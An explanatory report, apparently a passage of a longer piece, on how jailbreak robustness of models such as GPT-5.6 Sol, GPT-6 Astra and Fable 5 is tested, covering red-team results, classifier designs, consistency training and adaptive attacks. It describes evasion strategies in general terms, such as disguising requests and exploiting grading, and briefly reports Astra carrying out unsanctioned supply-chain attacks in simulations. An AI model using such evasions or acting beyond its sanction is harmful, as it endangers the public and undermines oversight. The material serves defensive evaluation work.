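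| GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations | All findings addressed before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private organisations | No jailbreak that met the severity criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own searches | New jailbreaks that gave help with exploits |

OpenAI made several changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour jailbreak. AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. The other red-teamers' results are more reassuring, but they cover only the attacks those teams had found. In biology, sustained expert work got past the model's own training, but the safety reasoner (the monitoring model that checks responses) then identified the most serious jailbreaks.

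AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each one. In every round, AISI found at least one universal jailbreak in cyber, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits, and they seemed to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

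OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, roughly what 1,000 chips could do in a month. The best attack from that search solved 10% of the CyberGym tasks before further fixes. AISI's experts apparently did better within hours, although OpenAI has not published a score for their attacks on the same tasks.

**GPT-6 Astra and later models.** OpenAI reports that the four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met its criteria. OpenAI also retried earlier cyber jailbreaks, and none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and the company then added mitigations. One measured part of that work used about 200,000 GPU-hours. This figure is not comparable with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6 because it covers only some of the searches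 and counts only the computing used by the model under attack.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". The red-team results also suggest this, but a different mix of people searched for the jailbreaks. OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing includes no test by AISI, the group that had broken GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI did study Astra, and reported in September that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, but that study concerned the model's own behaviour rather than jailbreaks. AISI's red-team posts from March to late November 2026 covered subjects such as sabotage, cheating and monitoring. Until AISI or a similar group publishes a jailbreak test of Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, nobody outside OpenAI can say how many hours that group's experts would need to jailbreak either model.

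The bounty result suggests that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 are hard to find. People reported minor jailbreaks that summer, and 0DIN found that some known ones still worked, but these don't contradict the result because nobody showed that any of them was universal. The result should not be assumed to hold for Fable 5.1, which did worse than Fable 5 in Franco's automated tests.

### Why FAR.AI and AISI got different results for GPT-5.6 Sol

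FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak, while AISI found one in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing. The two groups searched in different ways, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

FAR.AI's attacks were static, so it did not revise and retry an attack that the safeguards blocked. The attacks drew mostly on published techniques, which a developer can study and train against.

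OpenAI gave AISI's experts information that made it much easier to revise an attack after each failure. They could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought (the text it generates before reaching a decision), the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. An expert with this access knows which layer stopped an attempt and often why, whereas an ordinary user may see only that the answer stopped.

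The two groups probably also tested different versions. AISI attacked versions from before the 9 July launch, and OpenAI then worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported. FAR.AI ran its attacks in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July, so it may well have tested the repaired system.

Both results can therefore be right. A skilled team with time to experiment would probably have found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, while someone copying techniques from the internet probably would not. Without inside information, such a team would need more hours than AISI did. FAR.AI could run AISI's jailbreaks on its own 72 cyber requests to see whether they also pass its 75% threshold.

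### From "none found" to "robust"

Failing to find a jailbreak is good evidence that a model is robust only if the search would probably have found one that an attacker could find. That probability depends on who searched, what they could see, how long they spent, what they stood to gain and what they were looking for.

The hours are the easiest part to analyse. Let *m* be the average number of hours that a searcher needs to find a universal jailbreak, and *H* the total hours searched. If every hour offers the same chance of success, the chance of finding nothing is

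*e*<sup>−*H*/*m*</sup>

For 1,000 hours, this falls below 5% when *m* is less than about 330 hours. If the bounty result is taken at face value, a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is therefore unlikely to take less than about 330 hours to find on average. By comparison, AISI needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 in cyber.

However, the hours may not be equally useful. The formula needs the hours spent by people capable of finding the jailbreak:

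| Share of the 1,000 hours from capable searchers | Useful hours | Average search time that the result makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | Under 330 hours |
| 5% | 50 | Under 17 hours |
| 1% | 10 | Under 3.3 hours |

In the last case, the bounty would still miss, about 19% of the time, a jailbreak that takes a capable person six hours to find on average. Total hours also don't show how the time was divided. If finding a jailbreak requires 40 hours of learning one system, 100 people who spend ten hours each will never find it, but one team working for a month might find several.

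Experience with a particular system also helps attackers. OpenAI's o3 joined Gray Swan's 2025 competition late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it. By then, participants had presumably spent weeks improving their attacks on other models. The Astra result deserves some weight because OpenAI says the private teams had learned its policies and safeguards over several launches and still found nothing that qualified.

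Testers' access makes a large difference to what they find. The Astra teams could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which is more than the public sees. The outside testers of GPT-5.6 seem to have had more information, since OpenAI also showed them the safety reasoner's chain of thought. The Astra teams' more limited access could explain part of the change from several jailbreaks to none. OpenAI's own staff, who could see Astra's chain of thought and the internal policies, did find new jailbreaks.

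A bounty normally pays only for success, so participants must judge whether the search is worth their time. A 1% chance at OpenAI's top biology reward of $50,000 is worth $500 on average, which would not cover many hours of expert work. AISI's staff are paid whether or not they succeed, so they don't have this reason to stop early. A bounty participant who finds a jailbreak may also keep it for later or sell it elsewhere. Gray Swan's competition offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successes, speed and being first, which rewards quick, easy attacks over one very broad jailbreak.

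The same findings can be reported as "several" jailbreaks or "none", depending on how success is defined. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak passed OpenAI's first screening if it produced prohibited output on multiple test examples. For Astra, the teams had to show that an attack got past more of the policy, and OpenAI then used ExploitBench to check how much of its ability the model kept. A jailbreak that got a few forbidden answers but damaged the model's hacking skills might have counted for GPT-5.6 in July but not for Astra in September. The newer criteria are more relevant to harm, but the change makes the two results hard to compare. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system, which would help if they also applied it to old results.

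Finally, the tested system has to be the one people use. AISI could not confirm the last fixes to GPT-5.5 because of a faulty configuration, and developers keep adjusting classifiers after release.

The Fable 5 bounty relied on people inventing attacks, and FAR.AI's leaderboard used a broad set of fixed ones, so their results support each other. They make it fairly likely that a universal jailbreak of the June and July versions was out of reach for casual attackers, but they do not make it likely that no such jailbreak existed. AISI had broken every earlier system it tested, and OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model based on deep learning.

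Finding a universal jailbreak is much more conclusive than failing to find one. A single confirmed case proves that the tested version had a serious weakness, even if few people looked for it.

### Public claims with a secret method

In June 2026 the red-teamer Pliny the Liberator made a jailbreak claim about Fable 5, which Anthropic disputed. In July Pliny made another public jailbreak claim and withheld the method. Withholding a method is reasonable because anyone could use a published universal jailbreak until the developer blocked it. AISI also does not publish its working attacks on commercial models.

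AISI's findings are still far more credible than a post on social media. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, so AISI could not choose only those that its jailbreak handled well. OpenAI could then examine the attack, and it published the finding in its own safety document despite its commercial interest in a better result. A post that doesn't describe its method usually has neither safeguard, and readers may not know which model wrote the answers.

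That was a problem with Pliny's claim in June. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the published outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The first claim is plausible, because a weaker model answers most of the requests that Fable's classifiers block. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This finding is less persuasive, because a jailbreak that evades the classifiers may also be hard to spot in a review, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

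Someone who claims to have a jailbreak can prove it without making the method public. An independent group could write new requests, watch the claimant run them on the deployed model and have experts grade every answer, including the failures. The claimant could also give the method privately to the developer and to a body such as AISI. OpenAI asks its private testers for complete records of their attacks so that it can reproduce the attacks.

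Without a check of this kind, a claim like Pliny's in July is a useful lead for the developer but should hardly change anyone else's estimate of a model's robustness. Nearly every model has some narrow jailbreak, so a claimant would likely have a few striking answers to show whether or not they had found a universal jailbreak.

### Evidence from real misuse

Red-teamers look for jailbreaks because someone has asked or paid them to, but for attackers a jailbreak is only one way to get the result they want. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined jailbreaking from the attackers' side in an August 2026 study of their prompt logs.

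Such logs are more useful than screenshots because they can record failures as well as successes. They can also show whether an attacker needed a jailbreak at all. Someone who gets enough help from plain requests, from splitting a task into harmless-looking parts or from an open-weight model that doesn't refuse has no reason to spend seven hours looking for a universal jailbreak. Red-team timings can therefore be accurate and still overstate how well safeguards protect against ordinary crime.

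Prompt logs are a poor basis for estimating how often safeguards fail. Researchers tend to get them from attackers who were careless or got caught, and who may be less skilled than those who leave no trace. A log also records only what the model answered, not whether any code it wrote ran or the attack succeeded.

A lack of universal jailbreaks in attackers' logs would be especially hard to interpret. The safeguards might have stopped the attackers, or the attackers might never have needed to bypass them. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether each attacker responded to a refusal by giving up, rewording the request or switching to another model.

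## How defences are tested

Researchers test defences by attacking them, because attackers' logs cannot reliably show whether a safeguard works. A sound test measures how often static and adaptive attacks succeed, how much computation the defence uses, and how often it blocks or refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). Some of the attacks and topics should be new to the defence, because it may work well only on those it was trained on.

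### Why a low success rate is not enough

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful:

| Invented system | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 999,900 |
| Stops 95% of harmful requests, refuses 0.38% of harmless ones | 5 | about 3,800 |
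| Stops 95% of harmful requests, refuses 0.05% of harmless ones | 5 | about 500 |
| Answers everything | 100 | 0 |

Judged only by attack success rate, the useless first system is the best and the middle two are equally good. Harmful requests are so rare in this example that even with an error rate of 0.38%, about 98% of the refused requests would be harmless.

One fair way to compare two defences is to adjust both until they refuse the same share of harmless requests, then attack them. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this at Anthropic, setting their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

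Testers also need to know which refusals the developer intended. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use cybersecurity requests, and these blocks make up much of the safety margin. Deliberate blocks annoy users as much as accidental ones do. Better training data can remove the accidental blocks, but the company can remove the deliberate ones only by accepting more risk.

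Static attacks take little compute, and testers can run the same ones on every system. Their weakness is that a developer may have trained the defence on similar attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) warns that published static results can rank two defences in the wrong order. The study's eight full adaptive runs took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, so the compute required is not a good reason to skip adaptive tests, at least for small models.

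The choice of attacks affects test results even when no defence has been trained on those attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two comparisons, one of 9 defences against 19 attacks and the other of 9 defences against 9 attacks. No defence was best against every attack in either comparison.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most thoroughly tested defence of their kind. Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the model's output. They wrote a constitution that listed harmful subjects, such as the production of chemical weapons, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers on these subjects. The researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and added attacks invented by another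 model. They also included ordinary harmless text to limit over-refusal.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability *p*<sub>*t*</sub> that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as

*p*<sub>*t*</sub> > *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering *τ* stops more harmful answers and more harmless ones. It also stops harmful answers sooner, which matters because the user has already read whatever came before the stop. In a test with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the user would have seen harmful material before the stop in 117 cases.

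Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which it invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. To win the full reward, a participant had to use one technique to make the model answer ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports described a technique that achieved this, although nine described techniques that got answers to more than six questions.

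One report seemed to succeed on all ten because of a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier itself had worked, so testing it alone would have missed the error.

The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded the questions until they sounded innocent, and others gained points by having the model write very long answers. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

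The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product. The bounty showed that a very strict classifier could withstand thousands of hours of attack, but it did not test whether a usable one could.

To see what each layer contributed, the researchers replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system:

| Version | Attack success rate |
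|---|---|
| No safety training or classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. On these prompts, safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest.

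Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons alone. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, including some entirely new ones. Safety training alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and adding the classifiers raised this to over 95%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more for harmless chemistry questions, but few people ask these, so they have little effect on the average. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

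Covering more subjects led to more refusals. A version built by the same method to cover all four kinds of weapon wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. This is one reason developers reserve strict classifiers for a few severe domains.

The practical version blocked over 95% of unfamiliar automated attacks, but these attacks were static, and no bounty participant had attacked that version. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers later found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in a system of the same design. Each was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. Four of the 13 were universal, getting answers to all eight, and took an average of 27 hours to find.

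### The successor system

Cunningham and colleagues first switched to the classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request. They then put a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses more, so that the second runs only on suspicious conversations. Finally, they replaced the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the protected model has already computed.

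| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

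The savings follow from simple arithmetic. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per conversation, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *e* of conversations, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

In the third system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The total was therefore roughly 0.43*c*₂, where *c*₂ is the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. A probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055*c*₂. This is about an eighth as much, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues measured.

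The final system's gain in robustness is less certain than its saving in compute. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, they would have been expected to find about 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably harder to break, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate by how much. The comparison is also less reliable because the systems protected different models and the bounty's questions and rewards changed partway through.

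Most of the fall in refusals seems to have come before the new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own retrained version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

Participants found no universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,736 hours. They had not found one for the third system either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Zhu and colleagues later described an automated attack that evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Both results are good reasons to conclude only that these participants failed to find a universal jailbreak of the final system, not that none exists.

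### Consistency training

A model may refuse a plain harmful request but answer the same request inside a story. Consistency training changes the model itself, teaching it to respond to the disguised request as it would to the plain one.

In the older version of the method, the model answers the plain requests once, and developers train it to give the same answers to the disguised ones. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches a model to memorise the training examples. Their version makes two copies of the model. The student sees the disguised request and writes an answer. The teacher, which never changes, sees only the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. For each token *y*<sub>*t*</sub>, the training signal is

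*δ*<sub>*t*</sub> = log *p*<sub>student</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | disguised request) − log *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | plain request)

where both probabilities also take account of the answer so far. Suppose the student gives a cooperative opening word a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives it 0.001. Then *δ* is about 6.4, and training makes the student less likely to write that word. If the two agree, *δ* is zero and nothing changes. The student keeps writing new answers as it learns, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it currently makes.

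Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each paired with a role-play or scenario version, and tested them on different requests. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. Each attacker had 40 tries at each of 83 requests, and an attack counted as successful if any try worked.

| Model | Type of attack | No extra training | Older method | New method |
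|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Static | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Static | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Static | 36.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The two methods look about equally good when tested only with static attacks, but adaptive attacks show a clear difference between them on both Qwen models. The adaptive attacks also show that static attacks badly understate how weak the untrained models are.

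The older method's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, is misleading. Its training had wrecked the model:

| Model | Mathematics: untrained → older → new | Following instructions: untrained → older → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% → 87.6% → 88.6% | 84.3% → 45.3% → 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% → 57.4% → 59.2% | 84.1% → 76.9% → 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.6% → 6.8% → 88.4% | 74.1% → 10.2% → 62.1% |

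After the older training, gpt-oss-20b also scored 3.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would get 25%. It was apparently failing to answer at all, and a model that doesn't answer is very hard to jailbreak.

The new method did far less damage to gpt-oss-20b, but "minimal" understates its effects elsewhere. Qwen3-8B lost more than 21 points in mathematics, and all three models became worse at following instructions.

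All of the attacks in the test used role-play or scenarios, as in the training, so the results don't show how well the defence handles ciphers or machine-optimised strings. The attacker was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a skilled person might have done better. Even zero successes in 83 requests is consistent with a true success rate of up to 4.4%.

The most important gap is that Han and colleagues did not test the jailbreak-trained models on harmless role-play requests, which would have measured over-refusal. A model that had learned to refuse every story request would have scored just as well against the attacks, but it would be useless to a novelist.

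### Strong results that did not survive adaptive attacks

Han and colleagues used an adaptive attacker because of the results in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). That paper tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

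The attacks used existing methods. Each ran in a loop that proposed prompts, scored the defended system's responses, and used the most promising prompts to produce the next batch. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of cases where they could compare people with an automated search, the participants collectively succeeded in every case and the search succeeded in 69%.

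Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and attacks on it succeeded up to 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers trains the model on adversarial examples, and attacks on it succeeded 100% of the time. The other ten defences dealt mainly with prompt injection. For one of them, the reported attack success rate was 2% on a static test, but the adaptive attack reached 96%.

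The study is much better evidence about how to test jailbreak defences than about which ones work. It did not include Constitutional Classifiers. The four detectors it did include were mostly small classifiers, and the attackers could see their confidence scores, which users of commercial chatbots normally cannot. Even so, very different kinds of defence failed in the same way, and researchers had seen this years earlier with image classifiers. A near-zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks should carry little weight unless someone has also seriously tried to break that particular defence.

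Nasr and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence try to break it themselves, since they know best where it might be weak. They also recommend releasing the defence in a form that others can easily attack.

### Raising the attacker's costs

A defence that fails an adaptive test may still be worth having if it makes attacks slow and expensive. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers large computing resources and tested only whether each defence could be broken, deliberately not measuring how hard it was to break. They acknowledge that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers.

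*TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks over several messages, has a simple way to measure the added cost. It divides the attacker's average effort per request by the attack success rate:

cost per success = *average effort* / *attack success rate*

The test then divides the average number of tries per success with the defence by the number without it. Suppose an attacker averages 4 tries per request on an unprotected model and succeeds on 80% of requests, so each success takes 5 tries. With the defence in place, the attacker averages 30 tries and succeeds on 10%, so each success takes 300. The defence still lets one request in ten through, but each success takes 60 times as many tries. If no attack succeeds, the number of tries per success has no finite value, and the test can only set a lower bound.

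Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it. That standard is right for attacks by a determined state or a well-funded criminal group, but too strict for casual misuse, because most people will give up much sooner. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours for a later one, and the extra time would deter many non-experts.

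Making jailbreaks harder to find offers less protection when people can share them. If 500 people use a universal jailbreak that took 27 hours to find, the search time works out to little more than three minutes per user. Sharing a narrow evasion saves less time because each new topic usually needs new work. Making discovery harder therefore protects best against narrow evasions, and it protects against universal jailbreaks only if the developer also finds and blocks them quickly.

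### FAR.AI's minimum standard

Static tests are still useful for finding systems that are clearly inadequate. Timm and colleagues turned their leaderboard into a minimum standard: common jailbreak techniques, alone or combined, should not reliably get a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. They left adaptive attacks for a later version because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would be too expensive across thousands of attacks and hundreds of requests.

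The standard can show that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is robust. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that are easy to find and take few resources, and its developer could have prevented them with publicly described methods that competitors already use. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attack or to a technique outside the collection. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a robust defence must survive automated tests, but that surviving them does not prove it is robust.

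Two things could make a pass less informative over time. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers use the same method to generate training data for their safeguards. This would fix real weaknesses, but a model trained on these combinations might pass without being much better against other attacks. The leaderboard counts only successful jailbreaks, so a model that refused everything would pass. Fable 5 was tested while its classifier still blocked almost all of biology. A limit on over-refusal would make it harder to pass just by blocking more.

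### Which defences stop overrides and evasions

A general override defeats general safety training by suppressing the model's own refusals, but a separate classifier does not depend on those refusals. In the Constitutional Classifiers bounty, no successful attack used the well-known universal jailbreaks that state a harmful aim openly, although these worked on models without classifiers. An attacker must both get the model to comply and hide the subject from the classifier, which is harder than doing either alone.

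A classifier protects only the domain it covers. One for chemical weapons does not block requests about fraud, so an override that it blocks on chemical weapons can still work on fraud. This is probably much of the reason Davies's team found one model so much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harms.

The layers of a model's defences can change separately. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested against adaptive jailbreaks without its external classifiers, did about as well as GPT-5.5. It also reports that Sol's full cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Most of the added protection therefore seems to have come from outside the model's refusal training. The safeguards also block some harmless activity, and OpenAI lets affected users retry their requests on a less capable model.

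Narrow evasions are a different problem for classifiers because the attacker makes the request look harmless. Rewording requests to sound innocent was one of the two main strategies in the best bounty reports. A classifier that checks the answer has an advantage because a useful answer normally has to contain the harmful details, even if the question hides them. If the answer uses the same disguise, the classifier also needs the question as input, which is why Cunningham and colleagues redesigned theirs.

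General safety training covers more topics than classifiers do, so it offers some protection where no classifier exists. How well it handles an unfamiliar disguise depends on how well the training generalises, and results are mixed. When Sharma and colleagues trained models on successful attacks, what the models learned from ordinary text did not reliably transfer to code. Consistency training did generalise to new requests and newly written role-play.

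Consistency training can also only pass on behaviour that the teacher already has. If the model answers a harmful request in plain form, the training teaches it to answer the disguised form as well. So although the training can counter disguises that work on many topics, it can't teach the model to recognise a request as harmful if the model doesn't already do so.

Classifiers and safety training cover different weaknesses. For a severe domain with clear boundaries, a classifier is the stronger defence against overrides, and it helps against evasions if it reads the whole exchange. Other topics depend mainly on the model's own training, which a general override can disable on many topics at once.

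### Removing the knowledge

Some defences aim to keep harmful knowledge out of a model rather than make it refuse. A jailbreak may get a model without that knowledge to comply, but cannot get it to give a good answer. Developers can try removing dangerous material from the training data, or "unlearning", which means training a finished model to forget it. OpenAI says it filters some harmful content out of its training data, including sexual material involving minors.

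Some abilities are hard to separate out in this way. Much of hacking, for example, is ordinary programming and reasoning about software, and a developer could hardly remove those skills without making the model worse at other work.

Leaving certain material out of the training data makes particular sense for open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals and run it without outside classifiers, but neither step gives the model knowledge it never learned. They could try to add that knowledge by training the model on the missing material or by including documents in the prompt.

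When developers defend a model by filtering dangerous knowledge out of its training data, testers need to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals, and again after a determined attempt to restore the missing knowledge. Attack success rate is the wrong measure for this defence, because a model can agree to every request and still be of little use to an attacker. Testers should also check related harmless skills. Filtering takes the same ability away from security professionals as from criminals, and vetted access cannot give it back unless the developer keeps a second, unfiltered model.

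Sharma and colleagues point out that filtering training data is also inflexible. A developer who discovers a new danger can rewrite a classifier's constitution and retrain the classifier, but changing what a model learned from its original data may require retraining the whole model. Unlearning avoids full retraining, but they cite evidence that it often fails to erase the knowledge completely.
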